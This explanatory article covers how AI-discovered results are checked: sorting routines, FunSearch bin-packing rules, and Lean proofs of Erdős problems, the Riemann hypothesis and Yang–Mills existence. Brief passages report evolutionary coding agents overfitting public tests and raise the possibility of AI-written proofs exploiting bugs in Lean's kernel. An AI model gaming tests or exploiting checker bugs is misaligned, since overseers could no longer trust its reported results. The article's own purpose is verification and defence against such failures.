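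The number of instructions is also an imperfect guide to speed. Neri wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions and ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17-instruction version, depending on the compiler and processor. Neri timed AlphaDev's published assembly code, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the C++ version of that code in LLVM would run.

How much the routine speeds up a whole sorting program depends on the code around it. Mankowitz and colleagues measured improvements of up to 70% for sequences of five numbers, but about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000. In Justine's sorting function on one Intel processor, removing the small routines raised the speed from 255 to 275 megabytes per second. A user who sorts long lists should time the complete sort.

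### Packing rules on unfamiliar items

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and a rule must place each in a bin before seeing the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The standard rule, Best-Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch evolved rules for two kinds of input. In the first, bins have a capacity of 150 and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. In the second, bins have a capacity of 100 and item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, here a bell-like curve with most sizes between 20 and 60.

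Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared FunSearch's rules with Best-Fit on both kinds of input. The uniform instances come from public benchmark sets that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also used. The figures give the bins used beyond a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity:

| Items | Best-Fit | FunSearch's rule for that distribution |
|---|---|---|
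| Uniform, 120 per instance | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform, 1,000 per instance | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 1,000 per instance | 4.63% | 3.66% |
| Weibull, 10,000 per instance | 4.00% | 0.37% |

FunSearch's rules beat Best-Fit on the distributions they evolved on. Sim and colleagues tested five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Best-Fit came first overall, with 5.85% excess bins, and FunSearch's rule for uniform items came second. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last at 113.21%, using more than twice the minimum number of bins. It was the worst of the ten on every dataset, including one with a different Weibull distribution, so its last place doesn't depend on how the datasets are weighted.

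*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why the rules succeed where they do. The uniform rule accepts a bin if the item would leave at most 7 units free. Otherwise it looks for a bin where more than 21 units would remain, and an empty bin always qualifies. Suppose a bin has 70 units left and an item of size 55 arrives. Best-Fit puts the item there and wastes the last 15 units, because no item is smaller than 20. FunSearch's rule puts the item in another bin and leaves this one open for an item of size 63 to 70.

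Waiting only helps if enough items are still to come. Herrmann and Pallez found that Best-Fit does better on average than FunSearch's rule with fewer than about 90 items. Small items must also be rare. If 1,000 items of size 15 arrive, Best-Fit puts ten in each bin and uses 100 bins. FunSearch's rule stops at eight, because a ninth would leave a gap of 15 units, so it uses 125 bins.

FunSearch's rule also depends on the scale of the sizes. A simple way to test this is to multiply every item size and the capacity by 10. The packing problem is the same, and Best-Fit makes the same choices as before, but FunSearch's rule doesn't, because its thresholds of 7 and 21 are fixed. For example, putting an item of size 550 in a bin with 700 units left would leave 150 units, which is more than 21, so the rule accepts a bin it would have avoided before the scaling. At large scales nearly every bin passes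 this threshold, and the rule takes the first one, as the old First-Fit rule does. This probably explains how it could come second on benchmarks with very large bins, where its special behaviour rarely applied.

Testing every small instance would not have revealed the problem. With a capacity of 10, almost any item that fits into a partly filled bin leaves at most 7 units free, so the rule accepts the bin, much as Best-Fit does. Exhaustive testing works for sorting because only the order of the numbers matters, but bin packing also depends on their size.

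The Weibull rule is harder to check by reading. Its last line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, so storing the same bins in a different order can change the packing. A tester can find this dependence by shuffling the list of bins and comparing the results. Herrmann and Pallez had to compare the rule's decisions with those of a simpler rule, item by item, to discover that it usually avoids leaving a gap of less than about 21 units, a number that appears nowhere in the code.

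### Fair baselines for a specialised rule

Best-Fit uses no information about which items are likely, while FunSearch's rules came from a search that had sampled them. For a fairer comparison, Herrmann and Pallez built a rule that kept the idea behind the evolved rules but left the two thresholds adjustable. With the best thresholds for each distribution, their rule beat FunSearch's by 0.71% on uniform items and 0.12% on Weibull items. It also beat the evolved and standard rules on the other distributions they tried. Choosing the thresholds took minutes on a laptop, while a FunSearch run costs an estimated $800 to $1,400.

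The 0.12% difference is too small to matter much in practice. The more useful finding is that two numbers capture nearly all of the gain, and a user can choose them again when the items change. Sim and colleagues tuned the constants in the evolved rules on the original distributions, found little improvement across the benchmarks, and concluded that the rules were too specialised for tuning to help. But the success of the two-threshold version suggests that tuning on the new distribution would have helped, at least for the uniform rule.

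Herrmann and Pallez also found no earlier research on these distributions, so specialists had apparently not tried to beat Best-Fit on them before FunSearch did. They acknowledge that their own simpler rule came after FunSearch had shown that an improvement was possible. Knowing this may have helped them find the rule.

### Tests chosen by someone else

Testing on new instances from the same distribution can give a misleading ranking. Sim and colleagues evolved 900 instances with item sizes from 20 to 100, each of which one rule packed better than all the others. They then tested each rule on the 800 instances evolved to favor other rules. The best was one of FunSearch's rules for uniform items, which had evolved on the same range of sizes. It came within 1% of the winner on 28% of those instances, but ranked eighth on the 12 independent datasets.

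The person who chooses the final tests should not have designed the search, and should vary the kind of input as well as the random seed. For a packing heuristic, this means changing the size of the smallest item, the number of items, the capacity and the order of arrival. Data recorded from the intended use is even better, if the tester keeps it from everyone who adjusts the evaluator.

Programming contests already use private tests that contestants can't see. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, used such tests to rescore contest programs written by four evolutionary systems. Two of the systems overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems scored. On one problem, a system's programs improved on the public tests while their private rating fell by 1,610 points. Another system gained 1,606 private points on the same problem,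 so the problem alone doesn't determine whether overfitting occurs. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, too few to rank the systems reliably.

A search can also look for inputs that make a program fail. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) describes using FunSearch this way against Best-Fit. Each instance was scored by the average number of bins Best-Fit used over 10,000 random orders, divided by the minimum possible. After some simplification by hand, the search produced a family of instances with a clear pattern. One member has bins of capacity 12, three items of size 4 and four of size 3. The items fit in two bins, but only if each bin holds a single size. Best-Fit achieves this only when the first three items have the same size, which happens in one in seven random orders. A larger member has bins of capacity 110, ten items of size 11 and eleven of size 10. These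 also fit in two bins, but Best-Fit manages it in only about one in 29,000 orders.

Best-Fit is still a good general rule, so one bad instance is not enough to reject a program. The tester should run the same adversarial search on the new program and its rival, with the same computing budget, and compare how large the worst losses are and how likely such inputs are in practice. If the inputs come from people who could profit from a failure, the worst case matters even if it would rarely occur by chance.

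## Checking that a machine-proved theorem says what is claimed

A theorem covers every case its statement allows, unlike tests, which cover only the inputs that someone tries. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to search for a case where the theorem fails. But when people describe the theorem, they can still claim more than the statement Lean checked.

### What Lean guarantees

A theorem in Lean consists of a *formal statement*, which is the claim written in Lean's language, and a proof. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the proof. If every step passes, the statement follows from the definitions it uses and a list of axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, points out that Lean can't determine whether the statement is the one people had in mind.

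Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another lets Lean treat equivalent objects as one object, and the third is the axiom of choice. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem. The list has an extra entry if the author left a gap with the keyword `sorry` or declared an unproved result as an axiom. It doesn't include assumptions stated as hypotheses of the theorem, so a reader has to look for those in the statement itself.

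The guarantee doesn't cover whether a theorem's name matches its statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it.

Even familiar symbols can mislead. Rute (2025) posted a two-line example on the Lean chat forum. The first line makes a plus sign between natural numbers mean multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 times 0 is 0. The file builds without errors and uses no extra axioms, and Lean prints the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". To catch the trick, a tester has to compare the statement, including the definition behind the plus sign, with a trusted copy.

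### Mistakes that survive a proof

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for people reading claims of this kind, gives a false version of Fermat's last theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will compile, so the mistake shows up when someone tries to prove it.

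A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Suppose a theorem applies only when the sum of 1/(d − 1) over some set of whole numbers d ≥ 3 is at least 1. Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so 1/(3 − 1) becomes 0. If the author forgets to switch to fractions, every term is 0, so the condition never holds and the theorem is true only because there are no cases it applies to.

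### Erdős problem 124

That condition comes from a problem by Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing a great many. It is number 124 on a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's problems. In late November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved it in Lean. Harmonic co-founder Vlad Tenev posted that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", as quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

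Erdős had published two versions of the problem. One is from a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, and the other is from two problem collections of 1997:

```
Both versions:   3 ≤ d1 < d2 < … < dr
                 1/(d1 − 1) + … + 1/(dr − 1) ≥ 1

1997 version:    every large enough integer is a sum a1 + … + ar,
                 where a_i is a sum of distinct numbers
                 from the list  1, d_i, d_i², …

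1996 version:    if no number above 1 divides all the bases d_i,
                 then for each k ≥ 1
                 every large enough integer is a sum a1 + … + ar,
                 where a_i is a sum of distinct numbers
                 from the list  d_i^k, d_i^(k+1), …
```

Any a_i can also be 0. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* states both versions formally. It credits Alexeev with using Aristotle to solve the 1997 version and lists the 1996 version only as a conjecture.

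The 1997 version follows from *Brown's criterion*. Write some positive integers in increasing order, starting with 1. If each one is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, then every positive integer is a sum of distinct entries. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1 and the list is

```
1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …
```

with a separate 1 for each base. The entries up to 7 add up to 17, for example, and the next entry is 9, well below the limit of 18.

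The same check works for any bases that meet the condition. Let b be the next entry. For each base d, the list already contains 1, d, …, d^(m−1), where d^m is at least b. These powers add up to

```
(d^m − 1)/(d − 1)   ≥   (b − 1)/(d − 1)
```

Adding this bound over all the bases shows that the entries before b total at least b − 1 times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). The fractions sum to at least 1, so the entries total at least b − 1, as the criterion requires. The argument covers every positive integer, although Erdős asked only about large ones.

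In the 1996 version with k = 1, the list for the same bases is 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, which doesn't start with 1, so the criterion doesn't apply. Some integers, such as 15, are not sums of distinct entries, and the difficulty is to show that there are only finitely many of them. The condition about common divisors is also necessary here. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 have fractions that add up to about 1.05, but all their powers from the first upwards are multiples of 3, so any sum of those powers is too.

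According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Omitting a hypothesis usually makes a theorem harder to prove, but this one, k ≥ 1, limits which numbers may appear in the sums. Without it, each base supplies a 1, which makes the conclusion easier to reach and the condition about common divisors unnecessary.

Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, said he believed the formal statement faithfully expressed a stronger version of the conjecture on Bloom's site. Bloom agreed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. He added in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean chat forum (Nguyễn, 2025), that the AI had solved the easier version and that its solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one.

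Bloom thought the solved version was at the level of a competition problem and might have appeared in a competition, and so in the training data. He doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the problem, so its being open for nearly 30 years was weak evidence that it was difficult. Erdős may have miswritten the question in 1997, though Bloom called this speculation.

All three assessments are consistent. Aristotle proved a true theorem that matches a published question, and the missing scope condition is the publication the question came from. "Aristotle proved the version of problem 124 that Erdős printed in 1997" would have been accurate.

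### Problems that someone had already solved

A faithful statement and a valid proof still don't show that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Mathematicians had used the model to search the literature, and the solutions it found had already been published. Bloom called the post a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it.

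The misunderstanding came from the word "open", which on Bloom's site meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Bloom had started the site in early 2023 as a list for personal use, according to Quanta Magazine. Finding ten forgotten solutions was useful, but it is evidence of skill at searching rather than at proving theorems.

No proof checker could have caught this mistake, so someone has to search the literature separately, as with records for matrix multiplication. When the news about problem 124 reached the Lean forum six weeks later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked within 45 minutes whether the formal statement was right and whether the literature already had a solution.

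### How FrontierMath Erdős guards its statements

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that AI systems must prove or disprove in Lean. A mistake in the Lean statement of a conjecture could make it false or trivially true. A model could then disprove or prove the faulty statement and appear to have settled Erdős's original conjecture.

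Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones on the site, selecting for interest and apparent difficulty. The formal statements of 50 conjectures come from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions, Bloom selected the one that best represented the problem. AI tools wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed each for faithfulness. If Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one closest to the problem's spirit, usually the hardest.

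An earlier project shows why this selection matters. Its AI agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures and resolved nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, those nine belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. For two others, it settled only some of the parts or a variant. The seventh, number 741, concerns the "density" of a set, a term with three possible meanings. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and the third is still open. Counting each resolved statement as a solved problem would have given nine instead of four.

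To check submissions, the benchmark uses Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator takes a trusted file with the statement and a submission with the proof, and builds each in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where malicious code can't affect the result. It accepts the proof only if four things hold:

- The submission proves exactly the trusted statement.
- Every definition behind the statement is the same in both files.
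- The proof uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones.
- The kernel accepts every step when Comparator replays the proof from the beginning.

The check on definitions would catch a redefined plus sign like the one in Rute's example, but it can't catch a mistake in the trusted file, so the design also needs Bloom's review.

With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five.

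A formal theorem can also state less than its proof shows, as happened with one of the five. Problem 74 concerns graphs that are nearly *bipartite*, meaning that two colours are almost enough to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose that, for any n points, deleting at most f(n) of the lines between them makes two colours enough. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for some slowly growing f, three colours are always enough. The formal theorem states only that such an f exists. Adamczewski and Bloom think the argument works when f grows like log n / log log n, but that rate relies on a human reading of the proof.

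### Six checks

| Check | How a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Read every definition the statement uses | A definition includes or excludes the wrong objects |
| Test edge cases | Zero or an empty set breaks the claim, or nothing meets the conditions |
| Prove easy consequences | A well-known fact doesn't follow from the definitions |
| List the axioms | The list has more than the three standard entries |
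| Run an independent checker | It rejects a step or finds a different statement |
| Have a specialist compare the statement with the source | The paper claims more than the formal theorem |

The amount of reading varies enormously. Many Erdős problems need only a few short definitions on top of *Mathlib*, Lean's main mathematics library, whose maintainers check what goes into it. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions behind that statement take up about 5,600 lines, according to the Xena blog. As of 12 November 2026, the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional groups on the theorem's list.

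Xena considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly. This is reasonable, because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. The argument doesn't cover a definition so loose that it fits every group, which would make the theorem trivial. Someone checking the definitions should therefore look first for ones that are too broad.

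For edge cases, it helps to confirm that a concrete example meets all the theorem's conditions. For problem 124, the example could be the bases 3, 4 and 7. If the statement used rounded division by mistake, the test would fail because Lean would calculate the sum of the fractions as 0.

A reviewer can test the definitions in combination by proving easy consequences of them. Google DeepMind's page on problem 124 also lists known results about the same sums, including Pomerance's observation that the 1997 version fails if the fractions add up to less than 1. Proving such a result from the same definitions is good evidence that they describe the right sums.

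The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. AI agents are good at finding them, and developers had to repair Lean's kernel twice in August 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Since version 4.35, the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a proof with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is sound, provided set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a version of con-leche in a different programming language, which protects against bugs in Lean's compiler.

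The Lean Language Reference advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, takes the possibility seriously but had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Running the extra kernels takes little effort for most proofs, so it makes sense to run them anyway.

### When the paper and the Lean file differ

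Specialists often find the largest gap when they compare the code with the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Of 290 results with such code, Xena counted about 38, or 13%, whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but narrower result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so readers have to open a paper's Lean file to check whether it does.

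A formal proof may also differ from the written one even when the statements match. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. If the formal statement is faithful, this mismatch doesn't make the theorem less certain. But the Lean check provides little evidence that the written argument is correct, so anyone reusing a step from the paper must check that step separately.

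Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a specialist can still settle what a particular theorem means.

Software can help compare a formal statement with the paper's claim. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents a set of AI agents that translate a statistics paper into Lean one result at a time. One agent writes each formal statement, and another compares it with the paper before anyone tries to prove it. The software then stores a fingerprint of the statement so that later changes can be detected. If a proof relies on a result that the software hasn't proved, the software lists that result as a named hypothesis and gives the verdict "verified conditionally".

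Wang tested the software on three published papers, using the versions from before their public corrections. The software found the known error in each, at the step named in the correction. Without the software, the same language model reported some statements as proved although its formal versions were narrower than the paper's. Three papers are too few to estimate how often the software misses an error, but the result supports settling the formal statement before starting the proof.

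### Verifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written, 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The communities followed four criteria that Xena had published eight days before the release.

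The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib's formal statement is short enough to read in full. In ordinary notation, it says:

```
For every complex number s:
if  ζ(s) = 0,
    s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n,
    and s ≠ 1,
then the real part of s is ½.
```

Since n starts at 0 in Lean, the third line excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. These are the "trivial" zeros, and the statement would be false without the exclusion. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there. The condition s ≠ 1 ensures that this filler value can't affect the hypothesis.

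*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the Mathlib project that produced the formal statement. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes if its first term and its step have no common divisor above 1. A serious mistake in the definitions, including that of ζ, would probably have blocked that proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

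The statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know what they prove. Volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the technical checks on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out an altered definition in the library. A kernel called nanoda, written in another programming language, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads.

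Sutherland also recorded the checks that initially gave no verdict. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. The newer con-leche supported it and accepted the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A log should list declined files and timeouts separately from passes, although they are not evidence against a proof.

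That evening, the official kernel was still checking the exported proof. By the next day, the kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted it, and dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file.

Alpöge's release also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. People often call this the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but some use the name for much larger families. Sutherland states that "GRH" in the verification files refers only to Dirichlet L-functions, and anyone who quotes the result should include that condition.

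### Existence without a mass gap

OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem of 26 October 2026 is correct and has a limit that is easy to state. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as a precise mathematical object in four-dimensional space-time and that it has a *mass gap*. A mass gap is a number Δ greater than 0 such that every state except empty space has an energy of at least Δ.

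OpenAI's computer-checked proof establishes that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the mass gap was still open in late November.

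A quantum field theory can exist without having a mass gap. The quantum theory of light without charged particles is well defined, but it has no gap because a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. Physicists expect Yang–Mills theory to have a gap because that would explain why the strong force acts only over short distances.

It is therefore accurate to say that OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, but not that OpenAI solved the Yang–Mills problem. A reader can check the formal statement for this difference, because a theorem that settles the whole prize problem would have to assert that, for some Δ > 0, no state has an energy strictly between 0 and Δ.
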